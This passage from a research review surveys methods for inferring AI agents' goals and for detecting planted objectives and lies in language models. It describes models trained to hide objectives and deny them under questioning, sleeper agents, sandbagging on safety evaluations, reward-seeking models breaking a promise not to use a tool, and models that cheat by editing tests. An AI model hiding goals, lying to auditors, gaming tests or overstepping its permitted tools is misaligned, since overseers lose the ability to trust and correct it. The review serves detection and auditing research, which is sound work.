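to the reward for each move. Here γ is the discount rate, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, the Φ terms cancel, except for the one belonging to the starting square. Every path from that square changes in value by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

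Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and a third change that moves reward between an action's possible results without affecting the action's average reward. This holds only within one environment, so if the effects of actions change, two rewards that used to agree may favour different policies.

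Observing the agent in several environments narrows down which goals could explain its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who designs the environments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The result requires strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly, which are unlikely to hold for language models.

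### When the model of the agent is wrong

IRL also needs an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. The simplest is that it always acts optimally. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to

exp(β × value of the action)

so better actions are more likely, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Skalse and Abate found that the optimality model tolerates no error in this assumption. The Boltzmann model still works if researchers have the wrong β. But no standard model guarantees the right answer if they have the wrong discount rate or are wrong about the effects of actions.

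In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount rate may not give a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would. Suppose the agent's discount rate is 0.98 and researchers assume 0.99. Their algorithm could return the coin reward plus some shaping that cancels at 0.99. At 0.98, the shaping leaves a bonus of 0.01 × Φ for each step that ends on a given square, where Φ is that square's shaping potential. If Φ is 1,000 at the left end, the bonus there is 10 per step, while the coin is worth 1. The agent always walks right, but at its real discount rate the inferred reward favours staying on the left.

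This is a worst case, and an algorithm that prefers simple rewards probably wouldn't choose such a strange one. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of candidate rewards could avoid some of these failures, but then researchers must be sure the set contains the true reward.

Observers can't easily infer an agent's goal or its decision rule from its behaviour. An agent that seeks a coin and always picks its best move acts exactly like one that wants to avoid the coin and always picks its worst move. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to identify the reward and the decision rule together.

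### Scoring a candidate goal

IRL looks for the goal that best explains an agent's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how strongly the behaviour supports a given candidate. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well the candidate predicts the agent's actions with how well random guessing does:

MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

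Here a is the action the agent takes in situation s, n is the number of available actions, and q(a | s) is the probability a prediction q assigns to that action. The sum covers all decisions in a run, and E is the average over runs.

The predictions come from a candidate utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, q is the most random policy that achieves it. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the agent except its average utility. For a single decision, q has the Boltzmann form, and β is chosen to give the best fit.

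MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The best q gives these moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so its average log probability is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always moved away would score the same, because β can be negative.

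If an agent makes one choice, left or right, and always goes right, the coin and the exit each score 0.69 as possible goals while both are on the right. If the coin is on the left in half the rooms, the coin's score falls to 0 and the exit's stays at 0.69. If the coin is on the left in only one room in ten, it still scores 0.37, although the agent never turns left to get it. The score therefore depends heavily on which rooms the researchers include.

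MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. They scored each policy against the environment's reward, then searched for the utility function that gave the highest score, using a small neural network to represent the candidates. In one experiment, they varied how many squares counted as the goal and scored an optimal policy for each version.

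| Goal squares | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is generally weaker evidence of pursuing it. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the real reward did. The best-scoring goal was therefore not the one researchers had used to produce the policy, even in a toy domain with a known reward. With one goal square, the search found a utility that scored lower than the real reward, which can happen because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best utility.

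Another experiment replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, the environment's reward scored only 2.4, while the best utility found scored 26.1. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The reward's low score at 10% probably reflects a poor model of the agent's mistakes. A Boltzmann agent rarely makes a serious mistake such as stepping off a cliff, but a random move is as likely to be a serious mistake as a minor one.

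Computing MEG doesn't require a written model of the environment, but researchers must be able to run different policies in it, which may be impractical in large environments. They also have to choose which outcomes the utility can depend on. If it can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little.

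The score can't reliably separate means from ends either. If an agent can affect a door only through a switch, it will score at least as high for the switch as for the door.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would keep predicting behaviour when conditions change. This test can fail if observers don't know how the agent represents the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. Its goal is known, and it has learned the exact effects of both treatments in its training environment.

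Suppose there are five equally common types of patient. In training, only two of the types have a certain blood-pressure level. A second drug then gives everyone that level. The training data show how the first two types respond to treatment at that level, but not how the other three would. In one world model that fits the data, treatment B would help two of the other three types and treatment A none, so the overall recovery rate would be 80% with B and 20% with A. In another that fits equally well, A would help all three and B none, so the rate would be 80% with A and 40% with B. The system's past behaviour doesn't show which world model it has, so observers can't predict which treatment it will choose.

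Sometimes the data do settle the matter. Observers can rule out treatment A if

P(level and recovery, given B) + P(level and no recovery, given A) > 1

where both probabilities come from training. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It can exceed 1 only if more than half of the training patients already had that blood-pressure level, so prediction works best when the new conditions were common in training.

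Observing the system in several environments tightens the bounds. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can't rule out any action if the system knows only that something has changed, and not how. They also show that the bounds loosen if the system has learned a proxy for the intended goal, and disappear if nothing is known about how the proxy relates to that goal.

### The useless key

The study of GPT-OSS-20B discussed above, which decoded a map from the model's activations, also tested its behaviour. The model received each grid as text, with instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. Rotating or mirroring the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. This is evidence against the model following a simple habit such as "go right".

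The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of moves were not optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key, though some would have done so by chance.

In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, slightly less often than on the same grid without the key (75.5%).

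If getting the key were a goal in its own right, the model should take extra steps to get it in many situations. But on the grid without a door, it left the key alone in 83% of runs. A weak bias towards keys fits the results better, because the model took the key more often when doing so required no extra steps. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association to follow its instructions.

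Fetching a useless key could also be a simple error. The prompt explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. A model that applied this rule without checking for a door would make this mistake. Researchers could test these explanations by removing that part of the prompt, replacing the key with an unfamiliar object, or varying how many extra steps it takes to fetch the key.

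The researchers ran the probes on grids without keys, so the results don't help with this question. They do suggest that a mistaken picture of the grid may explain some wrong moves on ordinary grids. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map.

Overall, though, the decoded map fit the model's behaviour less well than the real grid did. About 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the map. Most moves that were not optimal on the map were optimal on the real grid, so many of the apparent errors in the model's representation of the grid may come from the probe.

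Interventions gave the map little support. Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Replacing them in every layer at once did change it, but only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the action. The main maps came from a different position in the text, just before the model began to reason.

### Is there a fact about what the agent seeks?

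In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (August 2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be seeking that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Each description can be refined further, and a score for one doesn't show that it is the right description.

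They also object that MEG treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects it to do. Game theory can handle such cases, but the calculations quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

They argue that looking inside the network doesn't solve the problem, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against goal probes, because these probes, including the successful Sokoban ones, usually read activations instead of weights.

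Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system and is not a property of the system alone. They accept that scores can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings.

Researchers who measure goal-directedness already accept much of this. MacDermott and colleagues base MEG on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal is justified when it helps predict behaviour. They describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may mean only that researchers chose the wrong variables. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to sceptics that MEG makes the interpretation explicit by scoring behaviour against stated candidates. It also concedes that a high score shows that behaviour fits some objective, not that the agent has that objective as its own.

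This reply answers the charge that goal attributions are arbitrary. Once researchers have fixed the candidates and the environments, anyone can repeat the calculation, and an agent that always goes right will score 0 for seeking the coin if the coin is on the left half the time. The reply doesn't solve the problem of detail. An agent that collects every coin in testing may be seeking coins or anything yellow, and the score can't distinguish these goals until someone thinks to test the agent with a yellow object that isn't a coin.

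## Detecting planted objectives and deception in language models

In a grid world, researchers can list an agent's possible goals and tell them apart by moving an object, such as a coin, that the agent may be seeking. A language model might have picked up almost any aim or habit from its training, and nobody knows exactly which ones an ordinary model has, so a detector's findings can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers therefore train a known flaw into a model, such as a secret loyalty that it denies when asked, and test whether a detector finds it. The planted flaw provides ground truth in a full-sized network that learned almost everything else in the usual way.

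Nobody knows how closely a planted flaw resembles one that ordinary training produces. A detection method developed on planted flaws may rely on traces left by the planting, and would then do worse on flaws that arise from ordinary training.

### Trojans in an image classifier

An early version of this test used an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 12 trojans into the classifier, each linking a trigger to a wrong label. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network label it "bullfrog". Four changed the style of the whole image, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that led to the label "cicada". The pasted pictures and styles worked 82–100% of the time, and the objects 31–43%.

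Researchers tested 16 saliency-map tools on photographs that already contained a pasted trigger. Most of the tools struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector, which only finds outlines. An unknown flaw would be harder to find, because the person looking for it wouldn't have photographs containing the trigger.

Feature-synthesis tools don't need such photographs. They construct an image that pushes the network towards a chosen label, and a person looks for clues in it. An image built to produce "cicada", for example, might contain something like the prongs of a fork. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two new ones on 1,000 people, who tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers.

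This test favored the tools, because people chose from a short list and the tools were aimed at the label the trojan was known to produce. Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because planting one tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and label. They point out that interpretability tools had rarely found previously unknown bugs.

### Auditing games

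In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek the approval of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to refuse to admit it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. The model also catered to reward-model biases that its training had not covered, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

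But the human teams audited a single model, and people can't play the game again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to audit. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, including flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, one using example conversations that demonstrated it and the other using 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

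The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched. The table shows some of the results, averaged over all the models.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
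| Continuing an answer whose first words are supplied | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used varied prompts written by a second AI model. They made almost no difference when the investigator had to write its own prompts. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely found this behaviour by chatting with the audited model, but when that model wrote the user's next message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

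Tools that read or change activations helped in some cases. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator found one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. Having the model continue raw text worked in 15 of 16. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

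Audit success depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Across all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger version. On the second group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Both groups used the same base model and the same 14 behaviours, so a benchmark with only the first kind of model would have made several tools look much more useful.

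Anthropic has also tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, which made them easier to detect than most of the models in *AuditBench*.

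### Traces of the planting

A detector might find a planted flaw by picking up traces of the training that planted it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for these traces by comparing each model's activations before and after that training. They used the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the planted behaviour.

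Suppose the extra training consisted of documents about baking cakes. On any one web page, the activations may change for many reasons. Averaging the changes over thousands of unrelated pages largely cancels those specific to each page and leaves the shift that occurs whatever the text is about. Minder and colleagues translated this shift into words and got "culinary" and "masterful". When they added a larger version of it to the activations while the model wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, the output turned into a cake-baking manual.

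Across 33 models with false beliefs, harmful habits or other planted behaviours, an AI investigator given this information identified the general subject of the training 91% of the time after at most five questions. An investigator without the information did so 39% of the time with up to 50 questions. For more specific descriptions, the success rates were 30% with the information and 1% without it.

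The probable cause is that all the training examples shared a subject. A model can predict such examples better by always favouring that subject, even when it is irrelevant. Minder and colleagues tested this by removing the shift from the activations. The models then predicted their planted training data less well, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

Broader training left much weaker traces, and the team found little or no trace from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to the 40,000 planted documents also reduced the trace considerably, and adding 80,000 mostly removed it. But the models then tended to absorb the planted facts less well, so researchers can't always plant a behaviour that is both firmly learned and realistic.

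This may partly explain the results in *AuditBench*. The document-trained models learned from material entirely about their planted behaviour, while half of the demonstration data consisted of ordinary conversations. But continuing raw text, the best tool for auditing the document-trained models, may have worked simply because those models had learned from raw text. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the traces as a reason why their models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws emerge more diffusely.

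### Probes for lies

A deception probe is trained to detect whether a model is deceiving someone. The best-known early success involved sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to write insecure code or insult the user. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic trained probes on generic pairs of exchanges, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by either "yes" or "no". These pairs contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the probes' AUROC was above 99%, which means that a random prompt that set off the behaviour almost always scored higher than a random one that did not.

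Anthropic found a prominent direction in the models' activations that represented whether a prompt would set off the behaviour, which explains why a simple probe worked. But the training had sharply distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it, and this may have created the direction. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have one.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) moved closer to realistic deception. They trained probes on an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, using prompts that told it to be honest or deceptive. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they then tested the probes on different situations where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. They reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while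 wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response. When they set the threshold as described, the probe caught 73.2%.

Results also vary with the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments for wrong answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than guessing on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70–80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason. The number of separate directions that carried information about deception ranged from 20 to nearly 100, depending on the model.

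Results were much less encouraging on Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a more varied test that included both prompted lies and lies induced by training. According to Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo probe and another leading detector performed close to chance in many settings. Either the detectors failed, or some of the models weren't really lying.

### When is a false answer a lie?

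Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers have no confirmed examples of strategic deception, the kind that matters most. They define it as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example correctly, researchers have to know what the model believes and is trying to do, which is what the detector is meant to determine.

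Smith and colleagues think that a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a reflex, without any idea of what those users believe, and they raise the same doubt about sleeper agents. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have misled its owner about needing the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The second, simpler explanation becomes more likely if the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical. A probe that detects such a reflex perfectly may not detect a model that deceives people in order to get something.

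Prompts can also elicit false statements that may not be deceptive. In one test, a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide. When the President asked about the documents, it said they were secure, but it also described its posture and steady voice as if it were writing a story. It may have been writing fiction, and an author who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader. In another test, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. It kept to this identity so firmly that Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed its belief about which model it was, in which case its answer was wrong but honest.

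Some models write out a plan to deceive before they answer, and Smith and colleagues accept this as good evidence of deception. However, a detector tested only on such cases may depend on the written plan and miss deception without one. Apparent deception in everyday use is also hard to label, because it usually has several possible explanations. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test current detectors on strategic deception, but they don't predict that the detectors will fail on it.

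Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 new models and checked their beliefs. One kind is trained to believe that the user is a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it chooses the feminine form of the verb. When the user asks about their gender directly, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female but answers that it has no information. On new tasks where gender was relevant, models of this kind built on Qwen 3.6 used the belief 78% of the time.

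The table compares three detectors on ordinary models prompted to lie and on these trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Pattern of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

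Wrong labels therefore do not fully explain the poor results on trained lies. The Apollo probe's threshold probably accounts for part of its drop, since its AUROC was still 0.75, which means lies usually scored higher than honest answers. The cause of the drop also differed between detectors. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector still did badly when prompts alone induced the gender secret, so this kind of lie was difficult for them even without extra training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training had weakened the signal it relied on.

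A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge a circularity in any such test, since researchers need some way to detect a lie before they can confirm it. The confirmed cases therefore exclude lies that no available method can detect.

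### Planting a belief instead of a goal

Another approach changes what the model believes without changing its suspected goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses it to study reward-seeking, which means doing what the model thinks is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that serves them. Changing what the model believes the grader rewards can distinguish the two.

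The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

gap = (how often the first copy used the style) − (how often the second copy did)

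where "the style" is the one the first copy's documents attribute to the grader. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe a conflict because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers planted goals in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, training separate versions to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified all three goals. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training, which had not firmly established the new goal in a model that already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, especially as the training had reduced the original model's lean towards the grader, but it shows that planted goals can be an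 unreliable standard for testing the method.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% when they said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In tests of coding style, gaps involving the grader also grew during training, while gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little.

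The documents gave o3 a belief but never showed a model acting on the grader's wishes, so any tendency to act on the belief should come from o3's earlier training. Both sets of documents also made the early version break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing two copies removes any effect that is the same in both. Using the same documents at each stage of training also means that a bias in them can't easily explain the growing gap.

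The method could still exaggerate how much such beliefs normally matter. Højmark and colleagues left ordinary text out of the training so that the models would recall the beliefs during tasks, but Minder and colleagues had found that planted material leaves its strongest traces when it isn't mixed with other text. Højmark and colleagues also did not compare the models broadly before and after the extra training. A small gap would be hard to interpret too, since it could mean that the documents had failed to instill the beliefs.

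### Flaws nobody planted

Two of the models that Højmark and colleagues tested come closer to having a naturally acquired flaw. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to pass by editing the tests. Researchers therefore know part of what a detection method should find, because the cheating is visible even though nobody had trained the models on documents about it.

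On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently judged gpt-oss-120b to be the more reward-seeking of the two models. This is mild evidence that the method works beyond planted goals, but it comes from only two models, and Redwood chose training that made cheating possible.

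Companies also run detectors on models during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Without knowing which episodes truly involved this awareness, nobody can say how many cases the monitor missed or how many it flagged wrongly. Anthropic had stronger evidence for another model, Claude Fable 5. Suppressing that model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was using the representation.

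*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on language models playing a game that gave them a reason to lie. The autoencoder features failed to detect the lies. They did separate some kinds of response to 149 insider-trading prompts, but those responses were categorized by whether the model made the trade, not whether it lied about it.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that deceived people under pressure. For falsified information, the AUROC was 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. AUROC compares every pair of deceptive and neutral cases, so it can be high even if many deceptive cases score below the few neutral cases that would set off a false alarm. Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a long task, because a run of 50 neutral turns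 would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if errors on different turns were independent.

The agents in this test were Google's Gemini models, but the probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. The probe could therefore detect signs of falsification in what an agent had written and done, but not in Gemini's own activations.

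## What causes the methods to degrade

Moving a method from a toy domain to a learned model usually changes the weights, the inputs, the size of the network and the scoring at once, and a worse result could come from any of these. The table gives a likely cause for each of the eight cases. Its last two columns are judgements, because few of the researchers tried to separate the causes.

| Method | Where it worked | Where it weakened | Most likely cause | Strength of the evidence |
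|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and robustness proofs | Aircraft networks, some image classifiers | Vision transformers, GPT-2, claims about unseen photographs | Missing specification; capacity, for unfinished proofs | Strong for the first, moderate for the second |
| Proofs in exact arithmetic | The network as a mathematical function | The same network in floating point | Wrong specification, since the proof describes a slightly different function | Strong, because anyone can run the counterexamples |
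| Complete explanations from weights | Networks with 10 and 32 parameters | A network with 432 parameters | Provenance gap | Moderate, from one closely studied network |
| Circuit discovery | Compiled transformers | Semi-synthetic transformers, GPT-2 | Provenance gap | Moderate for small networks, weak for GPT-2 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Synthetic data with few features | Synthetic data with many features, Gemma-2-2B | Weak scoring | Strong for synthetic data, indirect for Gemma |
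| Goal probes | Cheese in a maze, plans in Sokoban | The top-right corner, Craftax | Missing specification of a goal | Weak, from a few very different agents |
| Inferring goals from behaviour | Grid worlds with a known decision rule | New environments, unknown decision rules | Missing specification | Strong in theory, weak on how often it happens |
| Detectors of planted flaws and lies | Flaws planted by narrow training, prompted lies | Flaws planted in other ways, trained lies | Provenance gap and distribution shift | Moderate |

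### Designed and trained weights

Someone who writes a network by hand can give each unit one job and leave every unused weight at zero. Training scores a network only on its outputs, so it doesn't favor weights that people can read. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) measured the difference in game-playing networks. Two networks written by AI models used 4% and 6% of their weights, and the weights they used had median sizes of 10 and 30. A network trained by reinforcement learning used nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08.

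A learned model can also use a different algorithm from the textbook one. According to *Mind The Gap* (2025), networks learn shallow algorithms with many parallel steps more easily than long sequential ones. A researcher may therefore look for a textbook method that the network never learned. The 2-SAT transformer, for example, learned something close to brute force.

Designed weights also make proofs easier. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studied small, untrained networks that a language model wrote from plain-language descriptions. One checks whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid. It has 177,878 weights, only 2,674 of them nonzero, and the team proved it correct for all 9⁸¹ possible grids in under a second. The vision transformers in the verification competition have fewer than half as many parameters, but the best verifier left many questions about tiny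 image changes unsolved.

Rounding is also less of a problem in these networks. Most use small whole numbers or short binary fractions as weights. If every sum, counted in units of the smallest step, stays at or below 2²⁴, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can add the terms in any order without rounding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 written networks as exact on every input in a stated set, one of them after correcting a constant.

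But recognising a valid Sudoku grid and classifying a photograph are different tasks, so this contrast doesn't isolate the effect of training. Comparing designed and trained networks on the same task is more informative. Gupta and colleagues came close to this by running ACDC on compiled and semi-synthetic versions of the same programs, and ACDC usually scored at least as well on the compiled version. ARC knows what all 22 hidden units do in its handwritten network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers, but worked out only 5 of the 16 in the trained one, even though the trained network is smaller.

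Some trained networks resemble compiled ones more than others do. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to turn compiled weights back into programs, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals. Ordinary transformers aren't compiled from programs, but *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) found that some of them can be translated into programs too. Several of its comparisons suggest that success depends much more on whether a network still works on longer inputs than on its architecture. Training may sometimes produce a general algorithm that is nearly as readable as a designed one.

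A network trained to play Sokoban is the best evidence that training alone doesn't guarantee failure. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the planning algorithm it had learned, although its board-shaped activations probably helped.

### Different solutions to the same task

A method developed on one trained network may also fail on another that does the same job equally well. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks trained with identical settings. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) studied what makes solutions more or less alike.

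Huang and Rajan trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, such as remembering a value for a later comparison and keeping track of position from one's own movements. They trained each network until its error was close to the best achievable on its task. They then compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, looking at how the hidden activations changed over time, how far apart the weights were once the units were matched up, and how the networks behaved on sequences twice as long as those in training.

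Harder tasks made different networks more alike in their activations and their behaviour on longer sequences, but pushed their weights further apart. This is probably because a hard task has fewer workable solutions, but a network has to move further from its random starting point to reach one. A method based on activations might therefore transfer between two networks when a method based on weights does not.

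Huang and Rajan varied how strongly training reshaped a network's internal features. Stronger reshaping made activations more alike across networks on familiar inputs, but made behaviour on longer sequences more varied. Two networks can therefore have similar activations during testing and still respond differently to untested inputs.

### The same network on new inputs

Researchers can isolate distribution shift by keeping a trained network fixed and changing only its inputs. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues did this in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* with two existing maze solvers, DT-Net and PI-Net. Each has about 780,000 parameters and repeats the same block of computation, so it can run for more iterations on a harder maze. Both were trained on 9 × 9 mazes that had no loops and always started at a dead end.

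Both networks solved every test maze of the training kind. The team then changed the mazes in three ways:

- *Size.* With enough repetitions, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99 × 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but did worse above 59 × 59.
- *Starting point.* When the start no longer had to be a dead end, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell to 72% for DT-Net and 94% for PI-Net. More repetitions didn't help.
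- *Loops.* Accuracy fell rapidly for both networks as the team added loops, and again more repetitions didn't help.

DT-Net's mistakes suggest that it learned dead-end filling, which blocks off dead ends one after another until only the route remains. This works when a maze has no loops. A loop has no dead end, so the algorithm leaves it in the answer, and DT-Net did the same. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when both were wrong. Anyone who had varied only the size of the mazes could have concluded that DT-Net had learned to solve mazes in general.

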